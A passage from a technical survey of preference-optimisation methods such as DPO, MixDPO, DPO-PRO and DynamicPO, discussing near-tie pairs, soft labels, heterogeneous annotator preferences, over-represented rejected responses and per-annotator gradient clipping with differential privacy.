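*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings a language model gave its two responses when the dataset was made. This gap is never negative and does not depend on any model's margin, so it identifies near-ties but not contradicted labels.

The paper's method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs in order from the widest gap to the narrowest. For the 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback with a gap below 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. This avoids likelihood displacement, the risk of which is greatest when the two responses are nearly identical. The results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

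| Method | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, MixDPO with the same model scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. MixDPO's results also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 1 sent 18,653 pairs to supervised fine-tuning and lowered the length-adjusted win rate to 6.5%. Raising it to 1.5 lowered the win rate to 3.8%, about the model's starting rate.

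MixDPO gives only limited support to the idea that close pairs teach fine distinctions, because its supervised fine-tuning on those pairs uses only the chosen response. The model would learn the same thing if the pairs had no rejected responses.

### How far the results conflict

On UltraFeedback, Gao, Li and colleagues report that training without the hardest half of the pairs works much better than training on the full dataset, while Qi and colleagues report that training on only the hardest tenth works as well as using all the pairs. Both could be true if difficulty depends on the model. Gao, Li and colleagues rank pairs using reference models that start from the same checkpoint as the model they later train, so the ranking reflects which pairs are hard for that model. A ranking from a smaller model worked less well. Qi and colleagues use a separately trained selector, and found that switching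 between three such selectors hardly changed the result.

Response length may explain another part of the conflict. In the table above, Selective DPO nearly doubled the raw win rate, but its length-adjusted win rate was slightly below DPO's. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, although in their own tests a large gain remained after the adjustment. If the table's results are more reliable, dropping the hard half of the data and keeping only the hardest tenth both perform about as well as ordinary DPO.

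The experiments that compare equal numbers of easy and hard pairs all favour easy pairs for general quality, including those in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* and the instruction-following study. But most of these results come from broad benchmarks, on which a model can gain a lot by learning to tell a good answer from a poor one. A developer whose model has already learned this, and now needs to choose between two good answers, has more reason to keep the close pairs.

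### Softening a label

A developer can keep a close pair without treating its label as certain. If several annotators have judged the pair, or a language model has judged it repeatedly, the share of votes for response A, q, estimates the probability that A is preferred. DPO can train on q by weighting the loss for the label "A preferred" by q and the loss for "B preferred" by 1 − q. The margin between A and B then settles at the log-odds of q.

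Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that q is itself uncertain. Their method, DPO-PRO, considers every probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

and trains on the one that makes the current model's loss highest. The radius ρ sets how far p may be from q. The range is widest for an even split and shrinks to nothing when the vote is unanimous. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. If the model favours A, it is q − √(ρ q(1 − q)). If the model favours B, it is q + √(ρ q(1 − q)). Neither may go outside the range from 0 to 1.

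Let m be the model's margin for A over B. The losses for the two labels differ by exactly m, so the DPO-PRO loss equals

the DPO loss + c|m|,

where c is the distance from q to the worst case. This is the penalty on overconfidence, which costs the model most when it has a large margin on a pair that divided the voters. The table shows where the margin settles at two of the radii that Kim and colleagues tested.

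| Share preferring A | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.14 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At ρ = 0.1, the best margin is exactly 0 for any vote closer than about 65 to 35. DPO-PRO therefore treats a 60 to 40 split as a tie, which is cautious but discards the information that most people preferred A. As the last row shows, a single label counts as a unanimous vote, so DPO-PRO is the same as DPO on ordinary preference data. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such a label with a probability slightly below 1, but every pair then gets the same c, so the method treats close and clear pairs alike.

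DPO-PRO also strengthens the push towards a label when the model disagrees with it, whereas the methods that limit each pair's gradient do the opposite. If 90% of voters prefer A but the model favours B, the worst case at ρ = 0.1 is that more than 99% of voters prefer A, so training pushes the model harder towards A. This is sensible if the votes are reliable, but otherwise harmful.

The experimental results are mixed. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on UltraFeedback. They took preference probabilities from a reward model and moved them towards their opposites to imitate flips. At a 30% flip rate, DPO-PRO's best win rate was 27.8%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO. This contradicts their statement that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on the metrics based on that reward model. The formula suggests that DPO-PRO fell behind because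 30% flips make a true preference of 90% look like one of 66%, and at ρ = 0.1 the margin then settles at only 0.04.

DPO-PRO did win at a flip rate of 60%, by 24.1% to DPO's 21.8%. But most labels are wrong at that rate, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage. In a second task, the model wrote rules for allocating health workers' phone calls, using 9,500 pairs that a language model had judged ten times each. With 30% flips, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO 45.0%, but without flips DPO-PRO won only 35.3%. Adding errors should not nearly double a method's win rate, so these figures probably contain a lot of chance variation.

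### Ties and pair-specific margins

If annotators may declare a tie, a developer can add ties to the preference model itself. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* does this by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with either of two older models that have a third outcome. In one of them, the Rao-Kupper model, a response wins only if it is better by a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(m − α), P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(m − α) σ(−m − α).

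With α = ln 3, two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The loss for a tied pair is the negative logarithm of the tie probability, and its gradient pulls the margin towards 0 with a weight of σ(α + |m|) − σ(α − |m|). This weight is 0.67 at a margin of 2, 0.19 at 0.5 and 0 at 0. PLC-DPO's tie loss, by contrast, still pulls at half strength just above 0. A pair with a clear winner gets a weight of σ(α − m), which is larger than DPO's at every margin because a clear win is now evidence of a bigger difference. In the paper's translation and summarisation experiments, adding tied pairs to the training data made the model worse with ordinary DPO, but the tie-aware versions could use them without this harm.

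γ-PO, a method from 2025, needs no tie labels. It subtracts a separate target γ from each pair's margin, so the loss becomes −log σ(m − γ) and the gradient weight σ(γ − m). Pairs on which the model already shows a clear preference get a higher target, and ambiguous pairs a lower one. At a margin of 1, for example, a target of 1 gives a weight of 0.5 and a target of 0 gives 0.27. γ-PO therefore keeps close pairs in the data but lets them count for less, which makes it a milder form of dropping them. As with methods that reverse labels, an early mistake can confirm itself.

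### How a majority outvotes a stronger preference

Softer labels record how many people preferred each response, but not how much the difference mattered to them. Suppose users ask for a recipe, and answer A leaves out the allergy warnings that answer B includes. For 70% of users, A is slightly tidier and its reward is 2 higher than B's. For the other 30%, who have allergies, B's reward is 8 higher. On average, B's reward is higher by 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.0.

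If each person's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of labels favouring A is

0.7 × σ(2) + 0.3 × σ(−8) = 61.7%.

DPO settles at a margin of 0.48 in favour of A, the log-odds of this share. A policy that maximised average reward would instead have a margin of 1.0 in favour of B.

DPO goes wrong because σ levels off. People who strongly prefer B already choose it almost every time, so an even stronger preference barely changes their choices. If the users with allergies had only a weak preference, with a gap of 1, DPO's margin would be 0.83 in favour of A. Raising their gap to 8 lowers the margin to 0.48, and no gap could lower it below 0.475. Other remedies can make this worse. Dr. DPO at its default setting would push the margin towards A without limit. DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 would give a margin of 0, which is closer to the right answer, but only because it ignores both groups'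 preferences.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the general case, with unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, which also underlies IPO's target. The ranking therefore also depends on how often each alternative appears in the data, even though that frequency has no bearing on what people want.

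With more than two responses, the Borda count can rank a response first even though nobody much likes it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones of 1, yet DPO ranks medium first. The effect is slight, since a medium summary wins only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, which gives it a margin of about 0.01.

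They found a similar pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning. The fourth option had the highest average reward, but the third had the highest Borda count, even though it was no group's first choice.

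### What annotator records can add

No loss function can reliably identify the better answer in the recipe example from anonymous labels. Suppose everyone in a different population slightly preferred A, with a gap of 0.48. The share of labels favouring A would again be 61.7%, but A would now be the better answer. The labels would look the same in both populations, even though the correct policies are opposite. Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for any continuous preference model with at least two types of user.

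Asking the same person twice would tell the two populations apart. Where everybody has a slight preference, a person's two answers would match 53% of the time. In the divided population they would match 85% of the time, because the users with allergies almost never change their answer. (This assumes that people judge afresh each time and do not simply remember what they chose.)

Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct DPO. They train a separate model on pairs of judgements by the same annotator and use it to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people. They then add a term proportional to that variance to DPO's predicted preference probability. In a simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward. The correction comes from a Taylor expansion around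 the average gap, so it is least accurate when groups differ as sharply as they do in the recipe example.

If a representative of every user type labels every pair, a direct loss can recover the right policy exactly, but only from the pairs on which all the representatives agree. With n types, the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B are the exponential of the summed reward gaps, or n times the average gap. The method therefore applies the DPO loss to the unanimous pairs and multiplies the margin by n. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reaches the right policy has to discard every pair with a disagreement, which is a difficulty for the view that contested pairs are valuable information.

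Requiring every annotator to agree can also take a very large number of labels. Suppose ten annotators represent the recipe's users, seven who find A tidier and three who have allergies. All ten would agree on such a pair about once in three million times. In their test on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, Shirali and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating three annotators with different tastes in length and drawing new answers until all three agreed, which can't be done with real annotators. The trained Llama-3-8B then ranked 71.7% of test pairs in line with the average reward, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO.

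For practical use, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and using the average to relabel the dataset before applying DPO. Each contested pair then helps train the reward models for the types of user who judged it. This requires knowing each annotator's type and having enough labels from each type to train on.

It also requires rewards that are comparable between people. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a person's reward gap depends on how consistently they choose, so someone with a mild but perfectly steady preference looks the same as someone for whom the choice is vital. Shirali and colleagues treat the equally weighted average as the natural default, but say that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged groups more weight.

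## What over-represented rejected responses do to the model

Suppose a developer builds 1,000 preference pairs to make an assistant more helpful, and in 300 of them the rejected response is the same template, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The other 700 rejected responses are all different, and every label is correct. At the start of training each pair has a gradient weight of 0.5, so the template receives a total downward weight of 300 × 0.5 = 150, while a rejected response that appears once receives 0.5. The 300 chosen responses paired with the template are all different, so each receives an upward weight of only 0.5.

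### When the falling weight limits the push

Lowering the template's probability raises all 300 margins at once, so their weights fall together. To see how quickly, suppose every response's gradient has the same length, the template's gradient is the same after every prompt, and all other gradients are unrelated. A template pair's margin then grows through 300 pushes against the template and one towards its own chosen response, while an unrelated pair's margin grows through only two pushes. With β at 0.1, this is the situation when the unrelated pairs reach a margin of 0.1.

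| | Unrelated pair | Template pair |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Gradient weight | 0.48 | 0.034 |
| Fall in the rejected log-probability | 0.5 | 33.4 |
| Rise in the chosen log-probability | 0.5 | 0.11 |

The falling weight has cut the total push on the template from 150 units to about 10. Extra copies also have a diminishing effect. With 600 copies, the margin at this point would be 4.1 instead of 3.4. But by the time the push is this weak, the template is already more than a hundred trillion times less probable than before. A larger β would weaken the push sooner.

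The last row shows a problem that isn't visible in the labels. The template pairs have lost most of their weight because the model learned to avoid one sentence, and their chosen responses have risen less than a quarter as much as those in the unrelated pairs. The model has learned very little about good answers from the 300 chosen responses in the template pairs.

Adding pairs in which the template is the chosen response would stop the fall. If there are 100 such pairs, where the user asks for help with a crime, and the model doesn't distinguish their prompts from those of the 300 pairs where the template is rejected, the margin settles where 300σ(−s) = 100σ(s), at s = ln 3, or about 1.1. Without such pairs, the model may stop refusing even where it should.

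The weight also depends only on the responses in the pair. If lowering the template's probability makes other apologies less likely, that won't reduce any pair's margin unless the dataset contains pairs in which those apologies are chosen. Once the template is very improbable, lowering its probability further mostly adds to the squeezing effect.

### Frequency and the best possible policy

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what happens if training minimises the loss exactly. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. Two responses a and b then appear with a chosen at a rate of π_w(a)π_l(b), and with b chosen at a rate of π_w(b)π_l(a). The best margin is the logarithm of the ratio between these rates, which gives the policy

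π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β).

Doubling a response's share of the rejected responses, without changing its share of the chosen ones, therefore divides its probability relative to other responses by 2^(1/β). That is a factor of 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, being just 7% more common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones halves a response's probability relative to one equally common in both. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) considers the same relationship in reverse and proves that, if the chosen responses come from the reference policy, only one distribution of rejected responses leads to a given target policy.

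Treating chosen and rejected responses as independent is a strong assumption, because when annotators compare sampled responses, a response that is sampled more often will be both chosen and rejected more often. If all annotators share one reward function and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the optimum depends only on the rewards, and a response's frequency matters only because real training stops before reaching the optimum.

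How often a response appears in the data matters even with unlimited data if annotators have different preferences, because DPO then ranks responses by their Borda count. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses.

| | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
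| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, and no label is wrong. Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of their comparisons. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, while response 2 does so in only 52.0%, so every extra comparison with response 3 helps response 1 more than response 2. When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, DPO prefers response 2, which has the highest average reward. At 4%, it prefers response 1, with the switch at about 3.7%.

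The Borda counts of the two leading responses differ by about 0.1 percentage points at a share of 2% and 0.02 at 4%, so such a small change in sampling can reverse only a near-tie. In the survey about electric vehicles, Shirali and colleagues made a larger change, shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers, and a different answer came first.

Adding a near-copy of a response can raise its share of the data from 2% to 4%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that such near-copies can significantly change the rewards learned by the standard method of fitting a reward model. The paper proposes an alternative that gives a response less weight when the dataset contains similar ones. In a test on language-model answers to a single prompt, near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one. The paper did not study DPO,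 but DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry likelihood.

### When more rejected items stopped helping

The clearest report of harm from too many rejected examples comes from recommendation systems, where the prompt lists what a user has listened to, read or played. The chosen response is the item the user picked next, and the rejected responses are items the user did not pick. Unpicked items are plentiful, so developers use several per prompt. Direct multi-preference optimisation (DMPO) puts the average of k rejected items into a single DPO margin.

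Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, varied k, the number of rejected items, on the music dataset LastFM and measured how often the model picked the right item out of 21. Accuracy rose from 62.2% with one rejected item to 63.3% with three, then fell to 58.5% with fifteen, even though the training loss kept falling. The share of rejected items to which the model still gave at least as high a probability as the chosen one rose from 6.3% to 7.6% during training.

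The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. LastFM has 1,220 listening sequences, and if the test set is a tenth of them, a drop of nearly five points amounts to about six sequences. A second method, MPPO, also declined, but by less, from 69.2% with five rejected items to 66.5% with nineteen.

Hu and colleagues explain the decline by splitting the rejected side of the gradient. Let n_e of the k rejected items be easy, because the model already finds them much less probable than the chosen item, and let n_b be borderline. Group the sum over all k items by type, then multiply and divide each part by the number of items in it:

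average rejected gradient = (n_e/k) × (average over easy items) + (n_b/k) × (average over borderline items).

If 7.6% of fifteen items are borderline, about one item is borderline and fourteen are easy. Training can therefore reduce the loss by pushing the easy items even lower, while the borderline item contributes only a fifteenth of the average.

DMPO makes this worse because all the rejected items share one gradient weight. Suppose fourteen easy items have implicit rewards 6 below the chosen item's, and one borderline item has a reward 1 above it. The average gap is 5.5, so the shared weight is 0.004, and the borderline item gets a fifteenth of that. If each rejected item formed its own DPO pair instead, the borderline pair would have a weight of 0.73 and each easy pair 0.0025. The borderline pair would have 95% of the total weight, compared with 7% under DMPO.

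The remedy, DynamicPO, chooses which rejected items the model trains on at each step. If the model assigns any of them a higher probability than the chosen item, it trains on those alone. Otherwise DynamicPO sorts the rejected items into three clusters by log-probability and keeps the most probable cluster. On average it keeps 3.4 of the 15 items. It also gives each kept item its own β, which is lower for items close to the chosen one and far from the easy rejected ones, so that the model can move further from the reference policy to separate them from the chosen item.

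The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B with fifteen rejected items available.

| Dataset | DMPO | Always keeping the three most probable | DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 58.5% | 64.9% | 66.6% |
| Goodreads (books) | 53.5% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Steam (games) | 63.8% | not reported | 69.9% |

With nineteen rejected items, DynamicPO raised DMPO's accuracy on LastFM from 59.4% to 68.5%, well above DMPO's best result with any number of rejected items. Most of the gain comes from ignoring the easy items, since a fixed rule achieves nearly as much as the adaptive one. Adjusting β without either selection step left accuracy at 58.8%, almost the same as DMPO's.

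There are good reasons to doubt that the decline would appear in the same form in a chat model. Chat datasets usually have one rejected response per prompt, and ordinary DPO gives each pair its own weight. With a multi-item loss called S-DPO, accuracy rose from 63.9% with one rejected item to 67.5% with nineteen. Hu and colleagues think S-DPO may already give less weight to well-separated items. The abundant items in these experiments were also easy but varied, unlike copies of one template, and the models were tested on picking an item from a list rather than writing an answer.

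Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if its rejected response was already very improbable. A model trained on a chat dataset full of such responses could therefore spend much of its early training on distinctions it had already learned.

Transferring the selection rule to human preference data is riskier than transferring the diagnosis. The rule concentrates training on pairs in which the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, and these include the pairs whose labels are flipped. The methods that limit each pair's gradient reduce the influence of these same pairs. Hu and colleagues leave dialogue to future work and say that it would need its own definition of a borderline response.

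### Where the rejected responses come from

Taking every rejected response from one weak model over-represents that model's habits. Whether this matters depends on what those responses have in common. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of response quality by ranking five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model, then training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of them.

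The quality of the chosen responses affected the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than the quality of the rejected ones. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen one across the same range raised it from 25.8% to 36.5%. The choice of rejected response still affected scores on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, where the worst rejected responses gave 62.2% and the other three tiers gave 58.6% to 59.4%.

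Pan and colleagues explain the weaker effect theoretically. If two sets of rejected responses differ only where good answers are rare, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies is similar for both sets wherever chosen responses are common. They also show that DPO behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when β is small and the rejected responses are freshly sampled from the model being trained. The log-probability gradient of a model's own samples averages zero, so the updates that lower their probability cancel out on average.

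This suggests measuring over-representation against the model's own output. If the model writes the refusal template 30% of the time, then at the first step, 300 copies among 1,000 rejected responses add nothing to the effect of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If it writes the template 5% of the time, the excess is 25 percentage points, or 125 of the 150 units.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the source of the rejected responses, all of which were verifiably wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics problems, first using a stronger teacher's answers and then using DPO, with further teacher answers as the chosen responses.

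Rejected responses usually come from the student model itself, on the theory that it should learn from its own mistakes. On the programming problems, rejected responses from smaller models worked better for students of every size. The 14-billion-parameter student's average accuracy over four sampled answers was 58.2% after training with its own mistakes and 62.6% after training with those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 60.9%, so the student's own mistakes did harm, but only when it sampled its answers. When it always took the most probable token, training with its own mistakes gave 63.3% and supervised fine-tuning gave 62.5%.

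In one experiment, Cai and colleagues increased the share of rejected responses that came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced responses from a model of the student's size with the Llama model's responses, a quarter at a time.

| Share from the small model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.7% |
| 25% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 62.0% |
| 75% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 63.3% |

Accuracy rose at every step, so drawing all the rejected responses from one source is not harmful in itself, at least when they are varied attempts at different problems.

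In a more extreme test, Cai and colleagues replaced all the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.9% on programming problems, the same as with supervised fine-tuning, even though DPO lowered the probability of the gibberish more than that of any real response. This is somewhat reassuring about heavily repeated junk, but the run lasted only about 95 updates, and the test would not reveal damage to other abilities.

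Training with real wrong answers assigned to the wrong problems reached 62.0%, and training with the same answers after shuffling their code tokens reached 61.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from features common to many wrong programs. Repetition strengthens what the model learns from such features, so it can evidently be useful as well as harmful.

Cai and colleagues also found that rejected responses worked better when the student assigned them a lower probability. This need not contradict the fourth view, under which improbable rejected responses cause the most damage. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the typical token probability was about 68% in responses from the smallest Qwen source and 92% in the student's own, both far above the 10% threshold at which Gate-DPO's sequence-level gate halves the push.

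### Over-sampling a style on purpose

Ordinary preference datasets are skewed in style. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160 in a set of about 50,000 human comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) counts how often a feature occurs in the chosen and rejected responses of 2,500 training examples. Such counts are easy to compute, and they estimate the ratio that determines the optimum in Pan and colleagues' formula.

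Zhang and colleagues also skewed a dataset on purpose. They took 71,600 pairs with no lists or bold text and added a few in which the only difference was that the preferred response had this formatting and the rejected one didn't. They then trained a reward model on the data and measured how often it scored a formatted answer higher than the same answer without formatting. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time.

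| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000) | 79.5% | not tested |

About a hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference for lists. These pairs have an unusually strong effect because their two responses differ only in format, so everything else cancels and the remaining difference pushes the model in the same direction every time. The list results level off, as expected if the gradient weight falls, but the bold text results do not.

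Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to label responses from Llama-3-8B, and trained that model on the labels with DPO. The model already used lists and bold text often, and DPO made it use them more. This happened even with the reward model trained without the added pairs, so the deliberate skew explains only part of the change.

Drawing more responses for each prompt would not necessarily fix this kind of skew. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that using more accepted and rejected samples per prompt reduces bias in an attribute such as length, but the proof addresses bias that arises when a small sample doesn't represent its source. If the source produces mostly short or plain rejected responses, a larger sample will reflect that tendency more accurately.

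None of these experiments trained directly with DPO while varying the share of refusals, or of one response length, among the rejected responses. The formatting experiment is closest in subject, but it trained a reward model on the skewed pairs, while the mixing experiment by Cai and colleagues used the most similar method to study a whole model's output. The 150 units in the template example follow from the gradient formula, but these results do not measure how far a real chat model would lose the ability to refuse.

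## Does a limit on each pair also limit a group of pairs?

A limit on each pair does not limit the combined effect of many similar pairs. Suppose a developer clips every pair's gradient to a length of 1, and one annotator labelled thirty of the pairs in a batch. If the thirty gradients point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 5.5. If they all point the same way, perhaps because the annotator always picks the shorter answer, their sum has a length of 30.

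Lowering the maximum does not solve the problem. A maximum of 1/30 would reduce the annotator's total to 1, but it would also shrink everyone else's gradients. If all the gradients are equally long, the annotator's share of the update stays the same. Losses that give less weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts can also fail to limit such a group, because the model soon fits the group's labels if no other pairs conflict with them.

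### Clipping the sum

The group version adds up the gradients from a subset of pairs first and clips the total. If G_k is the sum of the gradients from annotator k's pairs in a batch, the update is

Σ_k G_k · min(1, C / ‖G_k‖).

No annotator can then contribute more than C, however many of the pairs are theirs.

For example, a batch might contain 100 pairs whose gradients all have length 1. One annotator labelled 30 of the pairs, and all 30 gradients push towards shorter answers. Fourteen other annotators labelled five pairs each. The gradients of these 70 pairs point in mostly unrelated directions, but each has a component of 0.2 towards longer answers, so the sum of each annotator's five gradients has length 2.4. The table shows the push towards longer answers under different limits.

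| Limit | From the one annotator | From the other fourteen | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | +14 | −16 |
| 1 per pair | −30 | +14 | −16 |
| 0.5 per pair | −15 | +7 | −8 |
| 5 per annotator | −5 | +14 | +9 |
| 2 per annotator | −2 | +11.6 | +9.6 |

Only the limits on annotators change the direction of the update. Their effect depends on how much an annotator's pairs agree, as well as how many there are. If the thirty gradients had been unrelated, their sum would have been 5.5, barely above the limit of 5.

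However, a limit on each batch does not limit a whole training run. If one annotator labelled 300 of 10,000 pairs and each batch holds 64, an average batch contains about two of that annotator's pairs. A limit of 5 would almost never apply, and all 300 pairs would have their full effect over the run. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this. Each step draws a batch of users instead of records, samples several records from each user, averages each user's gradients and clips the average. A prolific user takes part in no more steps than anyone else. Averaging also gives a user with one record as much influence as a user with thirty, whereas if the gradients were summed before clipping, users with more records could still have more influence below the limit.

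A group limit adds computation. The example batch needs fifteen separate gradients, one per annotator, compared with one for ordinary training and a hundred for clipping every pair. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, report that private training that clips each pair's gradient took six times as long as ordinary DPO for a model with 3 billion parameters. It also needed more than 80 GB of memory per processor, because frameworks that split gradients across processors never hold one example's complete gradient.

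Clipping a sum also shrinks every contribution to it, including any that are correct. With a limit of 5, the thirty pairs keep a sixth of their effect.

### Annotator, prompt, source or topic

A group limit protects only against the kind of group the developer chose. For example, a limit on each annotator's influence would not affect thirty similar pairs from one weak model if thirty different people labelled them.

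Grouping pairs by annotator suits careless or hostile labelling, but it requires records of who labelled each pair, which many preference datasets lack. Developers often have to group by the closest available substitute. For example, Chua and colleagues grouped emails by sender but grouped book summaries by book because the dataset did not name the authors.

Pairs can always be grouped by prompt. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) argues for this grouping in reinforcement learning, where a model writes G responses to each problem and a program checks the answers. If training clips each response's gradient to C, one prompt can contribute up to GC. If training combines the responses' gradients before clipping, the prompt can contribute at most C. The paper uses eight responses per problem, so the first limit is eight times the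 second. The same reasoning applies to a preference dataset that has four responses per prompt and uses all six possible pairs.

If each prompt's contribution is limited to C, a person who supplies k prompts can still contribute up to kC. Zhao and colleagues say that protecting people requires grouping by person.

They also point out that the bound fails if one group's data affects another group's gradient before clipping. This affects some methods that limit each pair. Dr. DPO divides every weight by a batch average, so 30 strongly contradicted pairs in a batch of 100 can raise the weights of the other 70 by up to 43%. In CompassDPO, 30 high losses can raise the threshold that determines which losses the method reduces. Adding a group limit to either method would bound the group's own gradient but not these indirect effects.

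Grouping pairs by the source of the rejected response targets over-representation directly, but clipping the group also weakens the pushes towards the chosen responses. In the example with 300 pairs that share a refusal template, the pushes against the template add up to 150 units at the start of training, while the pushes towards the 300 unrelated chosen responses have a combined length of only 8.7. Clipping the group's total to 15 cuts both by a factor of ten. A developer could clip only the rejected half of the gradient, but the result would no longer be the gradient of the DPO loss.

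Grouping pairs by topic is the riskiest way to apply a limit. Medical questions may make up a third of a dataset because users ask many of them, and a limit on that topic would reduce what the model learns from them even though their large share is justified.

### What happened when researchers limited contributors

The best comparison between limiting examples and limiting contributors comes from privacy research, although it used general fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model had trained on a particular person's writing by measuring how much more probable fine-tuning had made new texts by that person. A large increase suggests that the person's other texts were in the training data. The test can succeed only if those texts had a lasting effect on the model, so it roughly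 measures a contributor's influence.

They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, on news articles and treated each website as one user. They also created artificial users by inserting the same short phrase into every document from a real user. Clipping the gradient of each batch or of each example did not change how well they could detect these artificial users. The documents with the inserted phrase had gradients of ordinary length, so a limit on length affected them no more than other documents.

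Limiting the number of documents did work. The test's AUROC was 77% with 100 documents per artificial user, but close to 50%, the level of guessing, with five. Removing duplicate articles also helped, reducing the AUROC for real websites from 65.7% to 59.1%.

Their theory suggests why. Under idealised assumptions, the average rise in log-probability for a user's texts is at most αD, where α is the user's share of the data and D measures how much the user's texts differ from everyone else's. Limiting the number of documents per user lowers α, whereas clipping each example changes neither α nor D.

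Kandpal and colleagues measured traces rather than harm, and they did not clip a user's combined gradient. Chua and colleagues did, and compared this with keeping a fixed number of records per user. They trained GPT-2 on the Enron emails, where the median sender had two records and the most prolific had 5,049. Without privacy noise, keeping ten records per sender gave a perplexity of 19.5 on held-out emails, and clipping by sender gave 18.6 (lower is better). Clipping by sender lets training use all of a sender's emails over time, but keeping only a few records per contributor is much easier because it needs no change to the training code.

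### What privacy noise adds

The privacy methods use clipping to limit how far one contributor can move the model in a step, then add random noise to hide whether that contributor took part. Together, clipping and noise provide differential privacy. In its user-level form, removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

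This guarantee also limits the damage from a bad contributor, but at common settings the limit is very loose. At ε = 8, one contributor's data could raise the probability of an outcome from 0.01% to nearly 30%. At ε = 1, one contributor could multiply the probability by at most about 2.7, but five acting together could multiply it by up to about 148.

Adding noise can make a model much worse. In the email experiment, noise at ε = 8 raised the perplexity of the sender-clipped model from 18.6 to 29.9. Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller effect on mathematical problems, where private training retained 85 to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training. On common-sense questions, it retained 45%.

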